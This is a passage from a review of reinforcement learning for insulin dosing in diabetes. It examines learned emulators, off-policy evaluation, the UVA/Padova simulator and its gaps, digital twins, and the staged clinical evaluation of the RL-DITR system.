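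*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) used one learned glucose predictor both to train a program and to score it. Each hour, the program recommends a snack, a bolus or no action, and the predictor's output becomes the starting point for the next hour. Across models of 25 people, the best version kept predicted glucose in range 85.5% of the time, compared with 61.8% for random actions and 77.4% in the patients' own records.

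Two results suggest that this predictor understates how much glucose responds. Injections in the random policy ranged from 2 to 15 units, yet simulated glucose was below range only 5.9% of the time. Glucose also varied less under random actions than in the patients' records, with a standard deviation of 21% of the mean compared with 29%. Part of that gap may arise because each simulation lasted only a day, but random snacks and injections should not make glucose steadier.

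A second emulator trained on similar records, like the one used to check GlyTwin's advice, may make the same mistakes as the first. If insulin doses always matched carbohydrate intake in the data, both could predict that an extra unit of insulin has little effect on glucose.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, showed a shared error of this kind. They trained dosing programs on stored data from 30 virtual patients, then fitted a second model to the same data to predict how well each program would do. When they first averaged the data into two-hour or four-hour blocks, the second model predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved in the simulator. Its predictions were fairly accurate when the data kept its original timing.

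Averaging the data into time blocks had distorted the order of events. If a nurse raises the insulin rate because of a high reading in the same block, the processed data can show the increase first, as if it had caused the high reading. In intensive care records, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in over 70% of the paired readings and insulin changes that fell within the same block. They also reviewed 50 healthcare studies of reinforcement learning from stored data and found that 45 had evaluated their programs only on past records.

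### Estimating a new policy's results from past records

Off-policy evaluation uses records from one way of choosing treatment to estimate the results of another. The most direct method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. For patient i, the weight is the product, over every decision, of

(probability that the new policy gives this treatment) ÷ (probability that the behaviour policy gives it)

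Weighted importance sampling then averages the outcomes:

estimated value = Σ(wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight given to patient i and Rᵢ is that patient's outcome, such as time in range over a week. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* explains that dividing by the total weight makes the estimate less variable but introduces some bias.

A few patients can dominate the average, so researchers also calculate the effective sample size, for which *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives the usual formula:

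effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² ÷ Σwᵢ²

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the actual number of patients when all the weights are equal, but four patients with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of 13² ÷ 103, or about 1.6.

The effective sample size shrinks quickly as decisions accumulate. Suppose a policy always recommends the same dose, and clinicians chose that dose 10% of the time. If their choices were independent from day to day, the chance that a patient's record matches the policy for seven days in a row is 0.1⁷, or one in 10 million. Even a very large hospital database would probably contain no matching week.

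| How often clinicians chose the policy's dose each day | Expected matching weeks in 10,000 records |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 |
| 50% | 78 |
| 80% | 2,097 |
| 90% | 4,783 |

Published evaluations often have this problem. In the sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues found that only 25 of 3,855 test patients had treatment that fully matched the learned policy, and those patients' stays were about a quarter as long as the average. Another sepsis study, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), reports an effective sample size of 1.0 from 500 patients for one learned policy, which means a single patient carried almost all the weight.

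One response, used in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), is to soften the policy, so that it sometimes follows the clinicians, and to cap the largest weights. Softening alone would not be enough in the seven-day example. If the policy followed the clinicians' habits 10% of the time, it would still take about 2.7 million records to provide as much information as one fully matching record. Capping reduces the influence of the largest weights but biases the estimate.

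In diabetes, glucose readings show a result soon after each dose, so researchers can evaluate one meal at a time. In the example, a tenth of the records would then match. This approach leaves out how today's doses affect tomorrow's decisions, and it does not correct for confounding.

Other methods avoid the weights by fitting a model that predicts the outcome of following the new policy. Frost and colleagues used one of these, fitted Q-evaluation, as their second model. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, applied it to 44,894 stroke patients, for whom importance sampling had an effective sample size of only about 94. In one analysis, a learned policy did better than the physicians (p = 0.0002), but the outcome score depended heavily on the initial severity of each stroke. After Rhee adjusted the score for each patient's initial condition, the estimated gain fell by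 three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A diabetes study could make the same mistake by scoring treatments on final HbA1c without accounting for initial HbA1c.

A simpler check is to plot outcomes against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given, but this can make poor recommendations look good. Gottesman and colleagues found that patients did best when the gap was small even if the policy recommended random treatment or no treatment at all, mainly because sicker patients receive larger doses.

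*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that hospital patients tended to have better glucose control when their insulin doses were close to those recommended by RL-DITR, an insulin-dosing system. But the system learned partly by imitating clinicians, so its recommendations may be closest to the doses given to patients who are easy to treat with ordinary doses.

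Using several evaluation methods is sensible, but they can all be wrong together because they share many assumptions. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) therefore recommends treating agreement between them as a diagnostic.

### Remedies and their limits

A hybrid model keeps some physiological equations and lets a neural network learn the rest. *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (Zou, Levine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models could rank treatments correctly, using 143 exercise sessions from 78 people with type 1 diabetes. For each session, a model had to predict which of three changes, such as eating 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate, would lead to the highest average glucose over the next half hour. Guessing would be wrong 67% of the time, and most of the hybrid and fully learned models did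 no better. The hybrids generally predicted recorded glucose well, but they ranked treatments less accurately as the network replaced more of the physiological equations.

Zou and colleagues then added a penalty for wrong rankings during training:

total loss = (1 − α) × prediction error + α × ranking error

The number α sets how much the rankings matter. With a suitable α, the hybrid models ranked treatments far more accurately and predicted recorded glucose about as well as before. The method needs rankings that experts already know, for example that 5 units of insulin lower glucose more than 2.5 units. A model could also rank every dose correctly and still underestimate the size of insulin's effect by half, which would make its recommended doses dangerously large.

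Researchers can also train a network to follow a known diagram of causes and effects, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025). The result depends on whether the diagram is right and how much it specifies. Isaac and Patel built a delayed insulin response into their forecaster, but it still predicted an initial rise in glucose.

Conservative reinforcement learning lowers the predicted value of treatments that are rare in the data, so the program stays closer to treatments people have tried. Zhao notes that this limits extrapolation but cannot recover a causal effect that the data do not identify. For example, the penalty will not correct for confounding that makes a common dose look better than it is.

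The penalty also depends on which data define "unfamiliar". The best version of GUIDE used a conservative method but learned from days simulated by the glucose predictor, so the penalty favoured actions that were common in those simulations, whether or not patients had ever taken them. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in general, found that using a learned model to flag unfamiliar actions can give worse results than not flagging them if the model predicts poorly.

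A stricter option is to recommend treatments only where clinicians already differ. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* took this approach for low blood pressure in intensive care and kept an effective sample size of 705 to 785 out of about 1,000. However, the system can then choose only among existing practices, so it will not discover a better treatment that nobody has used.

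Lee and colleagues recommend checking what a forecaster predicts when only insulin or only carbohydrate is present. This takes minutes and would reveal a model in which insulin raises glucose. With real patients, there is usually no recorded outcome to compare with the prediction, so the test detects an effect in the wrong direction more easily than one of the wrong size. A model could also pass and still be wrong about glucose after a large bolus taken with a fatty meal.

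The most direct remedy is to collect data in which chance decides part of the dose. Suppose that at each meal, unless glucose is already low, software randomly raises or lowers the formula's dose by half a unit. This adjustment doesn't depend on the meal or on why the person wanted more insulin, so comparing the meals with raised doses to those with lowered doses shows the effect of one unit.

If one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL and glucose after meals otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 50 mg/dL, then 50 meals in each group would be enough to estimate the effect to within about 20 mg/dL. One person could provide all 100 meals in just over a month.

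Zhao describes a similar design, the micro-randomised trial, which randomises the same person many times. Researchers have used it for prompts from mobile health apps, such as suggestions to be active. Zhao cautions that rapid randomisation can be acceptable for an app but unethical for a high-risk treatment. A trial of insulin could randomise only small variations around a dose that is already reasonable. An emulator trained on such data could learn the effect of half a unit more or less, but it would have to extrapolate to judge advice to nearly double a dose.

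## What physiological simulators can and cannot show

A physiological simulator can calculate what would happen if someone doubled a dose, even if nobody in the records did. Its equations represent food and insulin separately, so it does not have to learn their effects from data in which the two nearly always occur together. But its results are only as good as those equations and the conditions the tester chooses, and both leave out much of ordinary life with diabetes.

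### Inside the UVA/Padova simulator

UVA/Padova, the most widely used simulator for type 1 diabetes, comes from the Universities of Virginia and Padova. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* (2022) describes its four parts: a virtual patient, a glucose sensor, a controller and an insulin pump. The controller, which is the algorithm being tested, receives a sensor reading every few minutes and sets an insulin dose. The pump model then delivers the dose, and the patient model calculates the next glucose level.

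The virtual patient is a set of compartments, or stores, that fill and empty according to equations. Carbohydrate passes through the stomach and gut into the blood. Glucose moves between the blood and the tissues, and insulin moves from under the skin to the blood and liver. The central equation tracks what adds glucose to the blood and what removes it, minute by minute:

change in blood glucose = glucose from the gut + glucose from the liver − glucose used by the brain and other organs that do not need insulin − glucose lost in urine − net flow into muscle and fat

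Insulin reduces the liver's output and increases the flow into muscle and fat, in both cases after a delay. A second equation describes how injected insulin reaches the blood:

insulin entering the blood per minute = k × insulin ready for absorption under the skin

*In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison* (Schiavon, Visentin and colleagues, 2020) fitted this step to data from 48 people who had injected degludec, a long-acting insulin. It estimated k at about 0.0007 per minute, so half of the insulin ready for absorption takes more than 16 hours to reach the blood. Mealtime insulins have a much larger k.

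The full simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 children under 11, 100 adolescents and 100 adults. They differ in weight, daily insulin dose, carbohydrate ratio and other characteristics, so that together they roughly cover the variation among real people (Kovatchev, 2012, *Diabetes Technology*). *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat et al., 2019) reports that the developers generated the adults first, then created the children and adolescents by raising or lowering insulin sensitivity. Results for virtual children therefore depend heavily on that adjustment.

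The sensor model adds measurement error, and the pump model delivers insulin in small separate amounts. Without these, a controller would look better than it is, because it would always receive the true glucose level and the pump would always deliver exactly the dose the controller calculated.

The first version of the simulator, from 2008, underestimated hypoglycaemia. Resalat and colleagues report that the 2013 version made insulin act more strongly at low glucose, added glucagon (a hormone that raises glucose) and revised the carbohydrate ratios and correction factors. The 2017 version added daily variation in insulin sensitivity. According to Schiavon and colleagues, this made the simulator valid for days with several meals as well as for single meals.

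Studies do not always use the latest version. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* (2022) used a commercial edition with 33 virtual patients and no daily variation in insulin sensitivity. Machine-learning researchers often use Simglucose, a free Python version with 30 virtual patients. It is based on the 2008 equations, so it lacks later improvements in how the simulator models low glucose and time of day. Lee and colleagues used an open-source Python version for their dosing experiment because the proprietary software accepts only algorithms built in a particular Matlab tool.

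### What the FDA accepted in 2008

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop control, in which an algorithm sets insulin doses from sensor readings. Human trials began three months later in Virginia, Montpellier and Padova, using a controller that researchers had designed entirely on the simulator.

The decision did not replace any human testing. Kovatchev calls simulation "a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". The early trials were supervised and took place in clinical settings. The first outpatient pilots of a wearable system began in October 2011, three and a half years after the first human trials.

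Schiavon and colleagues say the acceptance also covers preclinical tests of some insulin analogues (modified forms of insulin) and glucose sensors. Many papers shorten this to "FDA-approved simulator", which can mislead readers. An algorithm that does well on the simulator is not thereby FDA-approved, and the FDA's acceptance of the original program for one purpose does not cover every later copy for every purpose.

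### What simulation does well

Kovatchev reports that simulating a day for one patient takes less than two seconds, so one processor could run a 90-day test on all 300 virtual patients in under 15 hours. Colmegna, Toffanin and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Advances in Computer Simulation for Diabetes Treatment and Care*, write that simulation has allowed designs to reach human testing in months instead of years.

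Simulators also allow tests that would be dangerous and unethical to run on people. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (2011) lists sensor dropouts, large calibration errors, communication failures, unannounced meals and wrong carbohydrate estimates as examples. If a sensor reads 80 mg/dL too high at bedtime and the correction factor is 40 mg/dL per unit, a controller relying on that reading could give 2 units too much insulin. A developer can simulate that night for every virtual patient and count how many have glucose levels that fall below 54 mg/dL.

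Simulation can also help researchers plan a human trial. Schiavon and colleagues compared two long-acting insulins, degludec and glargine 300, in 100 virtual patients over 12 weeks. The main outcome was the share of time glucose stayed between 70 and 140 mg/dL, a narrower range than usual. The rule for adjusting the dose affected this outcome far more than the choice of insulin did. The share was 39.5% on glargine and 38.9% on degludec under one rule, and 56.8% and 57.4% under a stricter one.

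The team then randomly split the virtual patients into two groups of 50, and repeated this 100 times to see how often an ordinary two-group trial would find a difference. They used the results to design a real trial comparing the two insulins, but regulators did not use the simulation to approve a dose.

Simulation results are more convincing when a controller fails than when it passes. A controller that causes severe hypoglycemia in virtual patients who never fall ill or exercise is unlikely to be safe for people who do. One that passes may still be unsafe, because the simulation may omit the conditions that would expose a problem.

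### Comparing simulated and real glucose

In *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas*, Gingras, Smaoui and colleagues (2018) ran much the same test on people and on virtual patients. Their artificial pancreas delivers both insulin and glucagon, and the user selects a meal size instead of counting carbohydrate. Adults with type 1 diabetes ate a breakfast containing 75 or 45 grams of carbohydrate, once with the correct size selected and once with too large a size selected. Ten people completed the test for each meal, and the team simulated both meals with 15 virtual patients.

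The table shows medians for each group, with glucose converted to mg/dL. Mean glucose covers the four hours after the meal.

| | People, correct size | People, too large | Virtual, correct size | Virtual, too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 g meal: starting glucose | 157 | 144 | 99 | 95 |
| 75 g meal: bolus (units) | 8.1 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 75 g meal: mean glucose | 200 | 184 | 164 | 122 |
| 45 g meal: starting glucose | 131 | 162 | 95 | 95 |
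| 45 g meal: bolus (units) | 4.8 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 45 g meal: mean glucose | 185 | 175 | 167 | 126 |

When the correct size was selected, mean glucose was 18 to 36 mg/dL lower in the virtual patients than in people. Selecting too large a size lowered mean glucose by about 40 mg/dL in the simulation but by only 10 to 16 mg/dL in people, and the drop in people could have been due to chance.

Part of the disagreement comes from different starting glucose levels. The virtual patients began breakfast at an almost ideal level, while the real participants were already fairly high. At the 45-gram meal, the real participants happened to start 31 mg/dL higher on the day they received too much insulin, which hid some of its effect. Measured from the starting level, the larger bolus lowered mean glucose by about 41 mg/dL in both groups. This is rough because it subtracts medians, but it suggests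 the simulator reproduced insulin's effect about correctly for that meal.

For the 75-gram meal, the same calculation gives 3 mg/dL in people and 38 mg/dL in the simulation. A safety limit reduced the larger bolus for seven of the ten people, so they received little extra insulin. The simulation applied the same limit, but its virtual patients still received more than twice as much extra insulin as the real patients.

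The simulated and clinical results were closer for hypoglycaemia. Selecting too large a size for the 45-gram meal led to two episodes among ten people and three extra episodes among 15 virtual patients. For the 75-gram meal, there was one in each group. Gingras and colleagues consider the simulated and clinical results comparable, which is fair for hypoglycaemia, although the numbers are tiny. But the simulation predicted much better glucose after breakfast than people actually had.

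Simulated insulin levels can match measurements more closely. After eight days on the lower of two degludec doses, the average peak was 16.0 μU/mL in Schiavon and colleagues' virtual patients and 17.0 in real people. At the higher dose, the peaks were 24.0 and 24.1. But the team had fitted the insulin model to data from the same people, so the match does not show how well the model would predict levels in a new group.

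### What the equations leave out

An insulin dose that is safe on an inactive day can cause low blood glucose after a long walk. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* (2022) notes that UVA/Padova does not model the effect of exercise. Resalat and colleagues built a separate simulator that does, using data from 20 people with type 1 diabetes. They checked it by comparing time in range between those same 20 people and their virtual counterparts, not by testing it on new patients.

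**Meal composition.** The basic equations describe a meal only by its carbohydrate content, so pizza and white rice with the same grams of carbohydrate have the same effect. In real life, the fat in pizza can keep glucose high for hours. Sun and colleagues list the handling of fat and protein among the weaknesses of even the 2017 version.

Illness and stress can make insulin less effective for days. A tester can imitate an infection by cutting insulin sensitivity by 30% for three days, but the result depends on how good those two guesses are.

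Testers can add human errors to a simulation, as Schiavon and colleagues did with random errors in carbohydrate counting. It is harder to anticipate that someone will forget a bolus, see a reading of 300 mg/dL two hours later and take a double dose in frustration. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the simulated trials it reviewed did not account for adherence, dosing errors or other medicines.

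**Type 2 diabetes.** UVA/Padova's virtual patients with type 1 diabetes make no insulin of their own, while most people with type 2 diabetes still make some, in amounts that change with their glucose. A good score on these virtual patients is therefore weak evidence that a dosing program suits people with type 2 diabetes.

**Other drugs.** Several common diabetes drugs alter terms in the glucose equation. For example, semaglutide can slow stomach emptying, and dapagliflozin increases the glucose lost in urine. Adding a drug to a simulator takes considerable data. Sun and colleagues describe a dapagliflozin model that drew on 28 clinical studies and covers only that class of drug.

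### Digital twins and replayed days

Fitting the equations to one person's data should make a simulation more relevant to that person. Researchers often call the result a digital twin. Most of these models are fitted only once, but Balmus and colleagues reserve the term for a model that keeps updating with new data and guides the person's treatment. They know of no simulated trial that has used one.

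To simulate a particular patient with diabetes, software takes a few days or weeks of glucose, insulin and meal records and adjusts constants such as insulin sensitivity until the equations reproduce the glucose readings. It can then replay those days with one change, such as 7 units of insulin at lunch instead of 6. The replay repeats, unchanged, any rise or fall in glucose that the equations could not explain, such as one caused by a stressful meeting.

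Replay is trustworthy only for modest changes because different explanations can fit the same record. Suppose someone starts lunch at 120 mg/dL, records 60 grams of carbohydrate, takes 6 units of insulin and ends at 180. If each gram raises glucose by 4 mg/dL and each unit lowers it by 40, they should have ended at 120. One twin might explain the extra 60 mg/dL by a meal that really contained 75 grams. Another might assume that insulin is weaker in this person and lowers glucose by only 30 mg/dL per unit. Both fit the record perfectly, but they disagree about other doses:

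| Replayed dose | Twin with a larger meal | Twin with weaker insulin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units (actual) | 180 mg/dL | 180 mg/dL |
| 7 units | 140 mg/dL | 150 mg/dL |
| 8 units | 100 mg/dL | 120 mg/dL |
| 10 units | 20 mg/dL | 60 mg/dL |

The twins' predictions differ by 10 mg/dL for one extra unit of insulin, which hardly matters, but for four extra units one predicts a mild low and the other a glucose level that could be fatal. More days of data help to separate the explanations only if the person's doses varied for reasons other than meal size.

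People also react to their glucose, and a replay keeps the reactions from the original day. Suppose the same person eats a true 60-gram meal with insulin of normal strength but takes 8 units, which is 2 too many. They feel their glucose dropping towards 40 mg/dL and eat 15 grams of glucose tablets, which bring them back to 100. If the software replays the meal with the correct 6 units but keeps the tablets, glucose ends at 180, and the correct dose looks too small. In reality, they would have skipped the tablets and ended at 120. Researchers can add rules for when a virtual person treats a low, but those rules are another assumption to check.

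Studies of digital twins in diabetes are still small. Sun and colleagues describe one that used 14 days of data from 15 older people with type 2 diabetes and did not include a randomised test of the resulting control system.

### Recent studies that used only simulations

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, tested a reinforcement learning program on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children from the Simglucose simulator. The program needs no carbohydrate counts. They combined it with predictive control, which forecasts the results of several possible doses and rejects any that look dangerous. The virtual adults' glucose was in range 72.5% of the time with the program, compared with 69.9% under standard dosing. The virtual children did much worse with the program than under standard dosing, at 55.2% compared with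 66.5%.

The new program's 2.7-point advantage in time in range for adults is less certain than it looks, because the underlying percentages don't add up correctly. The shares of time in the five glucose ranges should total 100%, but for adults they total 98% with the program and 103.5% with standard dosing. That 5.5-point difference is about twice the size of the advantage. Adults also spent more time below range with the program (1.6% compared with 1.0%), although both figures are well under the recommended limit.

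Huang and colleagues trained a separate program for each virtual patient and tested it on the same patient. Training took 400,000 decisions at five-minute intervals, or nearly four years of simulated time. The results therefore show how well a program can control glucose in a patient it was trained on for years, not in a new one. Standard dosing had no such training and used rule-of-thumb settings based on each patient's total daily insulin, though it did receive the carbohydrate content of meals.

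The safety check covers only the next 30 minutes, but rapid-acting insulin works for hours, so it could miss most of the harm from an excessive dose. The simulation varied meal sizes and times and included random snacks, but for only one virtual adult.

The reward was based on a glucose risk index that Kovatchev describes:

risk = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln glucose)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

The risk index is zero at a glucose of 112.5 mg/dL and about the same at 50 as at 250. A program that minimised this index alone would therefore treat 50, an immediate danger, and 250, a much slower one, as equally bad. Huang and colleagues added heavier penalties for low glucose, but the example shows how much a program's behaviour can depend on the scoring formula.

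*Are Large Language Models Dynamic Treatment Planners?* (Luo and Zhu, 2025) used Simglucose to test language models that had no training on the simulator. Each model received the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses as text, and set the insulin rate every 15 minutes for 16 hours. On a 100-point scale based on glucose risk, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 62.8 across 12 virtual patients. The best reinforcement learning program, which had trained on the simulator, scored 66.1. The language models generally did better with virtual adults than with virtual adolescents and children.

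Asking the smaller Qwen models to reason step by step increased time in range but also caused more severe lows. In one case, a virtual nine-year-old had a glucose level of 164 mg/dL and needed about 2.4 units of insulin by Luo and Zhu's calculation. Qwen2.5-7B's written reasoning gave over 30 units and a rate above 130 units an hour, but its final answer was 5 units an hour. The simulator received only that final number, so the nonsensical reasoning would not affect the score. The models tested date from 2024, and current ones are far better at arithmetic, so these errors may not recur.

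The same study shows that how well a program performs can depend on which virtual patients it trained on. One reinforcement learning program scored 27.7 across all age groups after training on virtual adults, but 66.1 after training on virtual children. All the virtual patients followed the same equations, with different constants. Real patients may differ from the simulator in ways that no choice of constants can represent.

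In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2026), Taku, Gupta and Singhal used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-term reward of each possible dose. They built their own simulated environment from the records of 12 people, so their results lack even the limited assurance that UVA/Padova provides. They trained the program for 10 episodes and plan at least 300 in future work. Even so, they conclude that such a system "can effectively personalize insulin dosing".

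They report a time in range of 64.1% for the program and 62.1% for an LSTM, the type of neural network that Lee and colleagues used to forecast glucose. But this LSTM predicts glucose and does not choose doses, so the figures seem to describe how often predicted glucose was in range, not what the treatment achieved.

The abstract also gives a mean glucose of 80 mg/dL. If that were correct and 64% of readings were in range, at least 16% would have to be below 70 mg/dL, four times the recommended maximum. Elsewhere, Taku and colleagues present the 80 mg/dL figure as a single simulated reading at noon.

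None of these three studies tested its system on people. A simple improvement would be to train a program on one simulator and test it on another, such as the one with exercise. If the score dropped sharply, that would suggest the program had learned quirks of the first simulator's equations. A steady score would be more reassuring, although different simulators can share the same simplifications.

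## The steps from simulation to a randomised trial

A dosing program that does well in a simulator still has to work with real patients, hospital records and doctors. Developers can test this in five steps: computer testing, clinician review of advice on past cases, silent running on live data, a supervised feasibility trial and a controlled trial. Each step should rule out the dangers that would make the next one reckless. Going in steps also makes sense because most medical AI advises people instead of acting alone, so its effect depends on its users and their workplace as well as on the algorithm (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*).

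Wang and colleagues reported most of these steps in a single paper on RL-DITR, the insulin-dosing system from Shanghai. They built it for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It uses a patient's records to recommend insulin doses, which a doctor can adopt or reject.

### Computer testing

RL-DITR combines a patient model, a learned emulator that predicts glucose, with a policy model that chooses doses. Wang and colleagues developed and tested both on the records of 12,981 inpatients, covering 119,941 days of treatment. They trained the policy model through interaction with the patient model and penalised it for departing from the doses that doctors had given, which kept it close to ordinary practice.

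In tests on stored records, the patient model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L (38 mg/dL). This error matters most when glucose is near the lower limit. If the model predicts 6.0 mmol/L (108 mg/dL) and is too high by the average amount, the true level is just under 3.9 mmol/L, the threshold for hypoglycaemia.

Researchers should also check the scoring formula at this stage. Wang and colleagues based theirs on the risk index that Kovatchev describes, but they gave the lowest possible score to every reading below 70 mg/dL or above about 220 mg/dL. A reading of 40 therefore gets the same score as one of 65 or 250. Tests on virtual patients could show whether a program trained this way recommends treatments with too high a risk of severely low blood sugar.

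Simulation can rule out plainly unsafe software. A developer should not proceed with a program that recommends more insulin as glucose falls, causes severe hypoglycaemia in virtual patients or does no better than a standard dosing rule. Simulation can't show that the advice helps people, because the virtual patients are equations or predictions.

Wang and colleagues also compared the policy model's doses with those that doctors had prescribed, and found an average difference of 1.10 units. They call this accuracy, but it measures how closely the model imitates the doctors, so a program that improved on the doctors would score worse than one that copied them. Their off-policy evaluation has the weaknesses described earlier.

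### Clinician review of past cases

In the next step, clinicians judge the software's advice for patients whose treatment is already over, so a bad recommendation harms nobody. Wang and colleagues chose two treatment days from each of 40 past patients, covering 226 insulin doses. RL-DITR and 15 physicians recommended doses for these cases. Three specialists with at least 15 years' experience then reviewed the plans without knowing who had produced them, and gave their own doses as a reference.

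| Source of the dose | Average difference from the specialists' dose |
|---|---|
| Five junior physicians (1–3 years' experience) | 1.46 units |
| Five intermediate physicians (4–7 years) | 1.27 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Five senior physicians (8–20 years) | 0.95 units |

RL-DITR did better than the junior and intermediate groups, but a small average difference in dose could still include a few dangerous doses. If 220 of the 226 doses were off by 1 unit and the other six were off by 8, the average difference would still be about 1.2 units. About 81% of RL-DITR's doses changed in the same direction as the specialists' and were within 20% of them. The other 42 doses did not meet this standard, and the paper does not report how many of them were too high.

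A review like this can rule out gross errors, such as a large dose for someone who has just had a low. If the reviewers consider even one dose dangerous, the developers should not move to the next step until they find its cause, however good the average is. Wang and colleagues instead report average safety ratings on a five-point scale, which can hide a single bad dose.

Software can agree with physicians without helping patients. Suppose the doctors in a hospital raise insulin too slowly, so that their patients' glucose stays at about 11 mmol/L (200 mg/dL). Software that copies them will agree with them almost perfectly and keep glucose just as high. If it raised doses faster, it might bring glucose down sooner but would look inaccurate. The specialists' doses are probably a better standard than the doses doctors routinely give, but they are still opinions about what would have worked. The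 three specialists also came from Zhongshan Hospital, one of the two hospitals that supplied the training records, so they may share the prescribing habits that RL-DITR learned.

A second review used patients from XuHui Hospital, which had supplied no training data. Three experts compared RL-DITR's plans with the treating doctors' actual plans in 40 cases, again without knowing which was which. They preferred the software's plan 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. The repeat shows that the experts' judgements were consistent, but it doesn't show that they were correct. The treating doctors may also have known things that the records left out, such as how much a patient had eaten.

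### Silent running on live data

During silent running, the software receives live hospital data and stores its advice where the treating doctors can't see it. This can reveal faults that don't show up in tidy historical records. A glucose meter may upload a reading an hour late, or a reading of 10 mmol/L may arrive without its unit and be read as 10 mg/dL. Hospitals often finalise diagnosis codes at discharge, so a program trained on complete records may rely on information that does not yet exist on a patient's second day.

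Silent running can't show whether the software's dose would have been better than the doctor's. If the software suggests 14 units of insulin and the doctor gives 10, the next glucose reading shows only the effect of the 10 units. The team can still look for cases where the two doses differ and ask clinicians to review them.

It makes sense to set limits before the silent period begins. For example, a hospital might refuse to proceed if more than one recommendation in 100 used an out-of-date reading, or if reviewers found any dose that could have caused severely low blood sugar.

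Wang and colleagues do not report a silent period. Before deployment, they tested how RL-DITR performed when they added random noise to the data and removed some readings, but such tests cover only the faults that developers think of. From November 2021, the system at Zhongshan Hospital showed RL-DITR's advice on the screen doctors used for their orders.

In May 2022, endocrinologists reviewed 40 consecutive plans at the bedside and used the ones they approved to treat patients. They considered about 70% acceptable. When they repeated the review after more than two weeks of working with the system, they adopted 77.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to growing trust. That would be welcome if the advice was good, but the doctors may also have become less careful about checking it.

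### A feasibility trial in 16 patients

Between June and October 2022, RL-DITR guided the insulin doses of 16 inpatients at Zhongshan Hospital for up to five days. Their mean HbA1c was 8.8%. Doctors reviewed the recommendations twice a day and adopted 90.2% of them. The patients ate standard meals at the usual times, and their other diabetes drugs stayed the same.

Mean glucose from finger-prick tests fell from 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) in the last 24. Time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below range barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

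The trial showed that doctors could use RL-DITR on a ward for several days without obvious harm, but it had no control group, so it could not show whether RL-DITR caused the fall in glucose. Regular hospital meals and the close attention patients receive in a trial may have contributed. People also tend to enter hospital when their glucose is unusually high, so some would have improved anyway.

Most importantly, doctors adjust insulin in hospital with or without software. To calculate how many patients they needed, Wang and colleagues assumed that mean glucose would fall by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11 mmol/L. They took these figures from earlier studies and from the hospital's own patients, whose insulin had been adjusted by doctors. In the trial, glucose also fell by 2.5 mmol/L. RL-DITR may therefore have done no better than the doctors would have without it.

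### What no severe events can prove

The absence of severe hypoglycaemia is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If each patient has a probability p of a severe event during the trial, the chance that none of n patients has one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with no events is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 0.17

If the true rate of severe events were 17%, about one patient in six would have one within five days. No hospital would accept that rate, but there would still be a 5% chance that none of the patients in a 16-person trial had a severe event.

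| Patients, none with a severe event | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The true rate of severe lows was probably far below 17%, but mainly because they are uncommon over a few days with any dosing method. In type 1 diabetes, where insulin is riskier, the rate given earlier was 36 to 41 episodes per 100 patient-years. Sixteen people followed for five days add up to only 0.22 patient-years, so even at that rate the group would have about 0.1 episodes on average.

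A feasibility trial can therefore rule out only very frequent harm. Investigators should pause it after any severe low that the recommended dose may have caused, and resume only once they understand why it happened. They should also stop if doctors reject so many doses that the trial no longer tests the software.

### How iNCDSS relates to RL-DITR

Another dosing system at Zhongshan Hospital, iNCDSS (insulin clinical decision support system), has completed a randomised trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). Several of the report's authors also worked on RL-DITR, but the two systems are different programs.

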